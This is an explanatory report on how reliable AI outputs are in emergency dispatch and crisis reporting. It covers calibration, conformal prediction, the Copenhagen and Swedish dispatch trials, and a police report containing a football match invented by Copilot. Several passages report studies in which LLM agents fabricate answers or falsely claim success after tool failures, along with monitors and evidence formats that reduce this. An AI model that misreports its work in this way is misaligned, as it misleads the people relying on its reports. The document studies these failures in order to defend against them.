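Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a university course, with 50 answers per question. On difficult science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate, so its consistency was a better guide to its accuracy.

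GPT-4.1 is now old, and Ding acknowledges that some of the official answers may be wrong. A small test of newer Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but at the same level of agreement, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

Buying a second supplier's model for comparison helps less than one might hope, because models that learned from much of the same text do not give independent answers. On the questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%), compared with about 31% expected by chance.

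A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but asking it the same question repeatedly is less likely to expose those that remain. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning reasoning on raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematical problems, that probability rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%.

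*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on one small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the results for general-knowledge questions. The last row combines internal probability with agreement.

| Method | Correct answers | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | AUC |
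|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 50% | 68% | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Agreement across five answers | 51% | 38% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Internal probability | 61% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Combination | 61% | 69% | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Asking the system to state its confidence as a number did worst on both calibration and ranking. On school mathematics problems the stated number was almost useless, with an average confidence of 99%, an accuracy of 65% and an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The combination was the best calibrated on the mathematics problems and on a reading test, but not on these questions.

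The calibration figures for internal probability and the combination look better than they would in daily use. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled both confidence scores to run from 0 to 1 across all the test questions, so the confidence in one answer depends on the other questions in the test. A dispatcher with one new message has no such set for rescaling its score.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

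Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a confidence figure, and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Suppose an agency wants the list to contain the correct label for 90% of incoming posts. It takes 99 past posts with known labels and, for each, subtracts the probability the classifier gave the correct label from 1, so a higher value means a worse prediction. It then sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.85.

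For a new post, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 15%, which corresponds to a value of 0.85 or lower. If it gives the Mill Street post probabilities of 55% for affected individuals, 35% for infrastructure and 3% for donations, it lists the first two. A long list shows the dispatcher that the classification is uncertain.

The guarantee holds even when the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier produces longer lists. But it requires the old and new posts to be exchangeable, which means any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. It also holds only on average. If nine posts in ten are routine, lists that contain the right label for 95% of routine posts and 45% of rescue calls still reach 90% overall. The method also needs a set of candidate answers to choose from, which a freely written situation report does not provide.

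Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested how easily the guarantee fails, using eight small models and a target of 90%. With the same settings in calibration and use, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Doula and Mühlhäuser then kept the models and the type of question the same and changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision, which operators reduce to save memory, between calibration and use. The lists then contained the right answer 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

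The effect varied between models and tests, and some mismatches instead made the lists longer than necessary. An agency can restore the guarantee for the settings it might use by calibrating under each one and adopting the most cautious threshold, but this makes the lists longer. The guarantee does not cover a setting that a supplier introduces later.

### When the next disaster is different

New events can make all of these methods unreliable, because each relies on earlier data. A change in the base rate, the share of messages that report real emergencies, is enough. During a flood, when one message in ten is a real emergency, the alerts a system marks as 90% certain might be right 90% of the time. On a quieter day, when one in a hundred is, those alerts would be right only 45% of the time. The system will still display 90% unless someone corrects for the new base rate.

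Errors in stated confidence can be harder to correct when the inputs change. One model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on Ferdous's darkened photographs, but its stated confidence barely changed. Agreement across repeated answers also offers little protection, since a model may misunderstand an unfamiliar kind of event in the same way every time.

Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to some of these changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gave more weight to past questions that resembled the new ones, and achieved higher hit rates than the standard method when the subject changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) examined changes in the mix of groups in the data. In its test on detecting hallucinations, the standard method stayed near its target on average, but its results varied more than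 the adapted version's. Reweighting requires some past cases that resemble the new event, and there may be none for an unprecedented disaster.

### Rating earthquake posts for plausibility

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, by Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, describes a system that builds confidence figures into crisis reporting. The system rates posts from Twitter (now X) about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, in Chile, California (twice), Nepal, Japan and Haiti. The paper reports using over 200,000 posts, but its counts for the individual earthquakes add up to 28,681, and it does not explain the difference.

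The system uses Gemma 2, a small LLM with 9 billion parameters, for every step. The model first sorts each post into categories such as affected people or damaged infrastructure. It then compares the post with impact estimates from PAGER, a USGS system that, soon after an earthquake, estimates shaking, likely damage and the number of people exposed. It rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system repeats this three times and averages the results.

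Finally, the system divides the posts at a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 50, and writes a separate report for each group. The researchers suggest these uses in the first hours:

| Plausibility | Confidence in the rating | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Brief the response team |
| High | Low | Monitor, or check selected reports |
| Low | High | Treat as a possible rumour or an isolated event |
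| Low | Low | Give low priority |

Douglas and colleagues did not test whether the ratings were correct. They tested whether the ratings varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of posts with plausibility score k. Entropy is zero if every post gets the same score and 2.32 bits if the posts are spread evenly over all five scores. Across the earthquakes, it ranged from 0.89 bits for Haiti to 1.82 bits for Napa, California. This shows that the model gave different scores to different posts, but not that the scores were accurate, since random scores would have come close to 2.32 bits. The reports for the four groups also differed in content, but they might also have differed if the system had sorted the posts by length.

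The confidence ratings in particular may be unreliable. Many were exactly 100, which fits the finding that models of this size nearly always report high confidence. Averaging also hides disagreement between attempts. If the model rates a post's plausibility 1, 3 and 5 in its three attempts, with a confidence of 100 each time, the system records a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 100. An analyst would learn more from the three separate ratings.

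The labels could also confuse readers. "Low plausibility, high confidence" should mean that the model rated a claim implausible with high confidence, but in places the paper describes these claims as ones their writers expressed confidently.

The system could also dismiss reports that are true but surprising. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a single high-rise in Bangkok that collapsed after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in distant Myanmar in March 2025, although the city had little other structural damage. A post about the collapse would have contradicted a regional estimate, so the model might well have classified it as a rumour. They instruct the model that a post can be plausible even if it contradicts the estimate, but nobody has tested how well the model follows this instruction.

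A post rated implausible may be the most valuable one in the stream. If PAGER already predicts cracked walls across a district, another report of cracked walls adds little, while a report of a collapsed tower could redirect the rescue teams. An agency should therefore rank posts by what is at stake as well as by how likely they are to be true. Suppose that learning of a collapse early is worth 500 times the effort of a phone call to check the post. The call is then worthwhile if the post has more than a 0.2% chance of being true, so a plausibility rating of 1 out of 5 would not justify ignoring it.

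The damage from all six earthquakes is now on record, so researchers could check how many accurate posts the system rated as implausible. They could also repeat the ratings without the PAGER estimates to find out whether the estimates help.

### How summaries lose uncertainty

Douglas and colleagues point out that automated reporting systems rarely pass on how uncertain their material is. The uncertainty can disappear gradually. A resident writes, "My neighbour thinks the bridge might have gone." A classifier labels the post as infrastructure damage, a category that doesn't record "thinks" or "might". An LLM then combines it with other posts and writes "Residents report bridge damage", and a later summary shortens this to "Bridge damaged". Each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before, but the last states a neighbour's guess as fact.

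Numbers can mislead in the same way when they lose their context. Suppose the classifier is 95% sure that the post is about infrastructure damage, the location software is 80% sure which bridge the writer means, and posts of this kind turn out to be true 70% of the time. If the three are independent and all the figures are well calibrated, the probability that this bridge is damaged is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 53%

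A report that prints the classifier's 95% beside "Bridge damaged" gives a correct answer to a different question.

Combining claims also hides uncertainty. If a route is usable only when the bridge is open, the underpass is dry and the road beyond is clear, and each condition has an independent 80% chance of being met, an ambulance driver has only a 51% chance of getting through. Yet the summary "The northern route appears to be open" sounds about as certain as each of the three reports behind it.

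## Do people catch the errors under time pressure?

People catch some of a system's errors, but too few for human review alone to make the system safe. They also overrule software when it is right. In a Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw a program's advice sent the next ambulance to the sickest patient more often than those who did not. By the trial's own measure, they would have done even better if they had followed every suggestion. More time does not guarantee better checking. An English police force had about a week to check a report and still left in a football match that an AI tool had invented.

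### How review can fail

Agencies often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will check each output, and some laws require human oversight. Whether the check helps depends on how many errors the reviewer removes and how many the reviewer adds. Let e be the share of a system's yes-or-no outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The share still wrong after review is

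e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but overrules 5% of the correct outputs, 8.5% are wrong after review. The reviewer has caught most of the errors but barely improved the result. If the supplier then halves the system's error rate to 5% and the reviewer works as before, 6.75% are wrong after review, which is worse than no review.

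Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, lowers c. A dispatcher might hear a caller say that her father isn't breathing properly, yet leave the call at low priority because the software has labelled it a fall. A missing alert can have the same effect, since a dispatcher who expects one for every cardiac arrest may listen less closely when none appears. Checking an output takes time, so a dispatcher with other callers waiting has a strong reason to accept it unchecked.

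Alert fatigue has the opposite effect to automation bias. After many false alerts, people respond more slowly or stop responding, even to true alerts. Baltimore's school weapon scanners raise thousands of false alerts a day, so a guard at one of them has little reason to expect that the next alert will be a gun. Telling staff to be more sceptical of software may reduce automation bias, but it could also lead them to dismiss true alerts.

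Loss of skill takes longer to appear. When software handles routine cases, staff get less practice at them, and they need that practice when the software fails. In the Copenhagen trial described below, the software processed only 75% of emergency calls because its servers were too small for the load.

There is little direct evidence from emergency work. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two of which were randomised trials. Both trials tested dispatchers handling real calls, but neither varied how much time the dispatchers had. They therefore show how people use AI advice in a hurried job, but do not isolate the effect of time pressure.

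### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Copenhagen's dispatchers, about 70% nurses and the rest paramedics, took part from September 2018 to December 2019. The software analysed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly showed or suppressed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

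The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had detected a cardiac arrest that a national registry later confirmed.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the software detected 85.0% of the cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

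Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had detected, which explains much of this puzzle. Perfect use of the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the alerts runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better.

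Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and the false alerts help explain why. About 82% of the alerts were false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances to people who were not having one. An alert that would have changed the dispatcher's response was thus right only about 3% of the time, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert that contradicted the caller's account was usually right.

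Alert fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell which of the caller's words had triggered one. The instructions may also have discouraged dispatchers, because anyone who heeded an alert had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. Asking the caller once more whether the patient was breathing normally would have taken only a few seconds, and would have been reasonable even for an alert with a 3% chance of being right.

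Sending all 1,519 extra ambulances might still have been worthwhile. That is 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, but it would have increased the total number sent by only 2.7%. This increase might be harder to accept in a city where patients already wait for an ambulance than in one with vehicles to spare.

The alerts could save little time because they appeared, on average, only about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert took 20 seconds from its appearance to recognise the arrest, and those who did not see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared.

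The trial randomised only calls that set off an alert, so it also could not detect automation bias on calls without one, where dispatchers might listen less closely because they had come to rely on the software. The software missed about 166 of the 1,110 confirmed arrests.

According to Lee and colleagues, a 2023 analysis by Blomberg's group found that the software often missed cardiac arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally, or had trouble with the language. The same things can mislead a dispatcher, so the software is likely to fail on some of the calls where the dispatcher most needs help. This may explain why adding the software helps less than one would hope.

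### Ambulance advice in Sweden

The second trial gave dispatchers advice when they asked for it. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024. It covered moments when an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In roughly half of cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient it rated at highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

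The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs, measured later by the crew or the hospital. Dispatchers with the advice were correct in 68.3% of 660 cases, compared with 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Random choice would have scored 55.7%, because ties counted as correct, so the advice almost doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. It also seems to have made them faster. The median time from selecting the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

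The main result is fragile (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that it can become non-significant if they repeat their procedure for filling in missing vital signs with different random numbers. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 cases because it had to go into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the random draw to get the advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

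Dispatchers followed the software's advice in 80.9% of the cases in which they saw it. Following it every time would have made them correct in 72.2% of cases. The published figures do not separate good advice from bad, but they allow a rough estimate if one treats each case as a choice between two patients with no ties and assumes that the software was equally accurate in both groups. The table shows how often dispatchers chose the patient the software ranked first.

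| | When the software was right | When the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers who could not see the ranking | 61% | 35% |
| Dispatchers who could see it | 84% | 73% |

Seeing the advice made dispatchers more likely to choose the marked patient, whether or not the software was right. Their accuracy improved overall because the software was right more often than wrong. As reviewers, however, they corrected only about 27% of its errors and overruled about 16% of its correct suggestions. By the formula above, their review raised the error rate from 27.8% to 31.7%.

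A dispatcher who follows a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily showing automation bias, because they may have heard no evidence against it over the telephone. The confidence colours are better evidence of bias, because they gave dispatchers a usable warning. The software was right in 78.5% of cases marked red and 67.4% of those marked orange, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often, in 81.7% and 80.3%. Showing dispatchers a confidence level may therefore not help them catch errors, even when the level is accurate.

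These figures do not justify removing the dispatchers. Before asking the software for advice, they set aside cases in which something besides medical risk mattered, such as the distance to a patient or a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The software did not make those judgements. Vital signs are also an imperfect measure of who needs an ambulance first, so some of the suggestions dispatchers overruled may have been worse than they look.

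The trial lasted long enough to give a first impression of alert fatigue and loss of skill. The odds that a dispatcher followed the advice fell by an estimated 2% a month, which may be chance but would add up to about a fifth over a year. Dispatchers working without the advice were equally accurate throughout the nearly four years, so there was no sign that they had learned from the software or lost skill by using it. This is a weak test of skill loss, though, because dispatchers still made every decision themselves and the trial included only about 8% of potentially eligible patients.

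### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting fans in the ground. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that the city council had banned them on the advice of a safety advisory group, which had acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police (statement reproduced by Westminster Brief). The most detailed account of the police's part is a letter to Mahmood from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, titled *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Cooke based it on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and called his views preliminary.

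The group advised on 16 October that Maccabi should receive no tickets. After public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report on the intelligence behind their assessment, so that the group could reconsider its advice on 24 October. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. A member of the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

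The invented match appeared in the report the force later used to justify its advice of 16 October, not in the briefing that preceded that advice. Cooke adds that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend the ban.

Several people could have stopped the error. Whoever ran the search could have checked a published fixture list for the match in about a minute. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to validate such material, but some of the report bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The officer planning the policing of the match wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The chair of the advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it. But the group relied on the police for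 that information, and Cooke found that the force's emphatic presentation left members little choice but to agree.

Each of these people could reasonably have assumed that someone earlier had checked the facts. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the match, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But if each reviewer trusts the one before, four reviews are little more effective than one.

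The force then failed to find out where the error had come from. The Sunday Times questioned the report's accuracy on 23 November, after speaking to the Dutch police about some of its claims. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. He told MPs the same on 6 January (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He blamed the error on "one individual doing one Google search", as The Spectator reports. He later wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and his assistant chief constable's. According to Radio Royal, he offered a "profound apology". He maintained that he had honestly believed the earlier account, and retired early that month.

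Better records might have settled the question quickly. Cooke found no evidence that officers had made notes at the time about several key documents. Nobody recorded the online meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

Cooke's wider finding concerns confirmation bias, which his inspectorate defines as a tendency to read new information as confirming existing beliefs, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. He lists seven other inaccuracies in the written report, all about Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. For example, the report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members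 of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a different match, in Paris.

All seven errors made the disorder or the visiting fans look worse. Random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions, so the pattern fits confirmation bias well. Deleting the West Ham match would have left all seven errors in the report.

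Cooke attributed only the match to AI, but in February 2026 the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) drew on confidential evidence that Copilot had produced more of the inaccurate material, according to Harris's *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (2026). The committee's report, as quoted by JNS, says that false AI-generated information gave "a misleading picture of the violence" in Amsterdam. LBC reports that the committee also found confirmation bias and a failure to carry out "even basic due diligence".

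The two explanations are compatible. Copilot could supply a false claim, and officers who already expected trouble from the fans had little reason to doubt it. The wording of the query may even have led Copilot to give the answer the user expected, which would be sycophancy, but Cooke's letter does not give the wording. Neither inquiry shows that the fans would have been admitted if nobody had used Copilot.

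*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because a report wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on board. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN's four unnamed sources said that an analyst had used AI both to interpret the intelligence and to write it up in the standard format, and that officials found the error only shortly before the planned boarding.

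### The comparison with people working alone

People working without software also misread information, omit it and cause delays. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers recognised between 46% and 98% of cardiac arrests. In Copenhagen, dispatchers missed more than a fifth of them, and only 56% of the arrests they suspected were real. An AI system that missed 15% of cardiac arrests would miss a smaller share than the Copenhagen dispatchers did.

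Strokes are difficult to recognise by telephone too. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen et al., 2026) examined 831 stroke patients first assessed by the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. Call operators suspected a stroke in 77% of them. The researchers then trained a model on call recordings and medical records. When they tested it on 14 strokes that operators had missed, it identified nine.

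That is encouraging, although 14 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The model also wrongly flagged about 20% of the calls that were not about strokes. Bergen handles some 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, so at that rate the model would raise roughly 11,000 false alarms annually. If about 400 of the calls were for real strokes, only 3% of the alerts would be correct. Operators might well respond to them as the Copenhagen dispatchers did to theirs.

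A single accuracy figure may not show what an agency would gain and lose by switching to a model. Lee and colleagues describe one that classified patients' urgency correctly in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It overestimated urgency less often (31.1% of cases, compared with 45.7%) but underestimated it more often (8.1%, compared with 6.7%), an error that can leave a seriously ill person waiting.

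People do not always agree on the right answer either. In another study in the review, GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of cases on which of several requests should get an ambulance first. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Many of the model's apparent errors were therefore in cases where one paramedic might have disagreed with another.

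Software and people with equal error rates would not be equally safe, because a fault in shared software affects every desk at once, and every agency that bought it. A tired dispatcher makes mistakes on one shift, and a colleague may not make the same ones. An agency should therefore compare the worst day it can expect from each arrangement as well as the average. It should compare people alone, software alone and people using the software, because in both trials people using the software did not match what it could have achieved.

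### Reviews that have caught errors

Neither dispatch trial compared forms of review, so the evidence on what works comes mostly from individual incidents. In those incidents, reviewers who caught errors usually checked a source other than the AI's output. The Sunday Times and the inspectors exposed errors in the West Midlands report by asking the Dutch police what had happened. Network Rail sent people to the bridge and learned that the photograph showing it broken was fake. Reviewers who looked only at the output did worse, as when Omnilert's staff forwarded the false gun alert.

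The Baltimore County school officials had a defined task and the authority to cancel the alert, and they caught the error, but the police came anyway. The result of a review therefore has to reach the people acting on the original output, preferably by the same route and at least as prominently.

The Swedish data also suggest that dividing the cases between software and dispatchers could work better than having dispatchers review all of them. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if the software had decided the cases where its confidence was high and dispatchers had decided the rest, the ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient 71.8% of the time, up from 68.3% when dispatchers could overrule every decision. Dispatchers would also have had more time for each decision, because they would have made only about half of them. However, the researchers made this calculation after the trial,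 and nobody has tested the arrangement on live calls. It also depends on the software's confidence remaining accurate when conditions change.

An agency can test its own reviewers by planting known errors in an exercise run at the pace of a real shift. If reviewers see 200 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and they correct 12 of the errors but overrule 9 of the 180 correct outputs, the number of errors falls from 20 to 17. Repeating the exercise with half the time per output would show how much of that small benefit remains under the time pressure of a real emergency.

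## What safeguards should be in place before anyone relies on the output?

Reviewers under pressure correct few errors, so most safeguards have to work before the output reaches them. Structured reporting has the best experimental support. In a test of six models whose tools had failed, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success, but only 0.8% did so when each reply had to include its evidence and limitations. The case for other safeguards, such as a manual fallback, rests mostly on reasoning and single incidents. An agency should therefore test the whole system, including its safeguards, on its own data before using the reports.

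### A source for every claim

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or software did to it. A list of sources at the end of a report doesn't tell a dispatcher which of them supports the sentence about the bridge, so each claim needs its own record. For "A woman on Mill Street cannot get down the stairs", it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
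| Original | Public post in Spanish, with a link |
| Posted | 18:42 |
| Collected | 18:44 |
| Processing | Machine translation, then an LLM summary, with the version of each |
| Location | "Mill Street" in the text, which software matched to a map |
| Checked by | Nobody yet |

If two reposts and a news article carry the identifier of the same original post, software can count them as one source. The source field can also show which claims need checking. For the football match that never took place, the field would have been empty or read "Copilot", and either would have been a good reason to check a fixture list.

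The model should not fill in this record itself, because it can invent a link as easily as a fact. *Decision authority*, a developer's account of an emergency dashboard, describes using ordinary code to keep a link only if the system retrieved that page during the same run. The dashboard also stores the age of the facts separately from the time of the last update, so a failed download cannot make old facts look new.

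*ClaimReceipt* (2026) tested machine-checkable evidence records for evaluations of AI agents and found that they added negligible running time. Having a person read the sources takes much longer. At 30 seconds per source, checking a report with 40 claims takes 20 minutes, while checking only the five most consequential claims takes two and a half minutes. An agency should decide in advance which claims someone must always check, such as evacuation routes and any statement that a place is safe.

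There is less evidence that provenance improves decisions. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a municipal pilot in which a system logged the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation. Staff rated their trust in it at 4.4 out of 5, but trust is useful only if the recommendations are right, and the rating did not measure that. Even an accurate provenance record can lead back to a false post or to a page that does not support the claim.

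### Comparing the answer with its sources

Grounding a model in source documents can prevent some errors, as the official alerts did in Fadurudeen's weather study. But the model can still misread the documents or add claims they don't contain, so software should compare the answer with the documents.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested such a comparison on four LLM agents. The agents had to complete 30 tasks using files, databases and web requests, and the researchers planted faults in these tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6% and asserted a wrong or unsupported one in 17.3%. In the rest, they admitted failure or gave no result.

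The researchers then added a monitor. Its code extracted the main values from each answer, rejected the answer if none of them appeared in any tool's output, and recalculated totals and averages. A stronger LLM also supervised the agent once an error appeared, and checked whether the final answer addressed the original question. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell to 10.8%.

Code should do every comparison it can, because asking an LLM directly whether an answer was fabricated worked badly. An early version of the monitor that did this rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five LLMs as judges of whether an agent had falsely claimed success, and none achieved an AUC above 0.65.

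The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. At three seconds each, that is about 19 seconds, which hardly matters for an hourly flood report but is a long time during a call about a cardiac arrest. Saving time elsewhere can be risky, since fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning.

Incomplete data remained the main weakness. When a tool returned only part of its data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. One agent received half of the rows, all of them real, and added them correctly, but it reported the sum of $32,000 as the revenue when the true figure was $48,750. An agent that received half a list of shelters would similarly undercount evacuees. If each feed also sends the expected number of records, code can detect a shortfall before the model starts. An agency should also check every important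 number separately, because this monitor's first test would accept an answer containing one real value and two invented ones.

### Observed, inferred and unknown

A report can keep facts, conclusions and gaps apart by giving each its own field:

| Field | Entry for Mill Street |
|---|---|
| Observed | A woman posted at 18:42 that water was in the kitchen and her mother could not get down the stairs. At 18:45 the upstream gauge showed the river within its banks. |
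| Inferred | A drain may have backed up, because the post reports water and the gauge is normal. |
| Unknown | Whether her mother is still in the house. Whether neighbouring homes have flooded. |

The first entry records the certain fact that a woman posted something, but leaves open whether she was right. The third field makes omissions easier to notice. If the form always has a space for whether anyone is unable to leave, that space stays visibly blank when a report doesn't mention it.

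Nobody appears to have tested these exact fields in an emergency service. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It used 100 tasks written so that a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Six models each replied to the request and the failure message under three sets of instructions. The first was only to give an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and required the model to disclose the limitation. The third, an "evidence contract", required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

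People scored all 3,600 replies. The table shows how often a reply claimed that an action or task had succeeded when it had not:

| Model | Basic instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
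| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The rate of invented details fell from 28.3% to 14.3% and then to 0.8%. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and then to 98.8%, so the models did not achieve this by refusing to help. The instruction to be transparent worked well for some models and poorly for others, but with the contract, no model's rate of invented details exceeded 2%.

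A form should always accept "unknown", because a model whose lookup has failed has no honest answer to "Is the shelter open, yes or no?" The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of request. Among the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, 85% of the basic replies falsely claimed success when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, compared with close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The tasks also differed in content, so this comparison is only suggestive.

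The contract changed the wording, the rules and the format together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The tasks were also artificial, mostly had one step, and never included a working tool. The results therefore don't show how often the format would lead a model to withhold a good answer.

Writing the fields adds little time, but nobody measured how long people take to read them. One set for each incident will be quicker to read than one for each sentence. The model can still put a guess under "observed". Code can reject any entry there that lacks a source, but it will not detect that the source said "might". The code should also record the operator as the source of anything the operator typed. Otherwise, the system could present a supervisor's belief as an observation, even if it rewords leading questions neutrally.

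### Two independent sources before an all-clear

A false all-clear can send people back into danger, so it needs stricter rules than a warning. The dashboard in *Decision authority* keeps an evacuation in force until at least two sources, at least one of them official, agree that it is over, and a person then makes the final decision.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Mill Street is still dangerous. A source reports it clear 90% of the time when it is safe and 5% of the time when it is not. After one such report, the chance that the street is dangerous is

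(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 2.3%

A second, independent report lowers the chance of error from 2.3% (one in 43) to about 0.13% (one in about 760). If the second source only repeats the first, the chance stays at 2.3%. A rule that requires two reports should therefore also compare where they got their information. A city website and a radio station that both rely on the same gauge count as one source.

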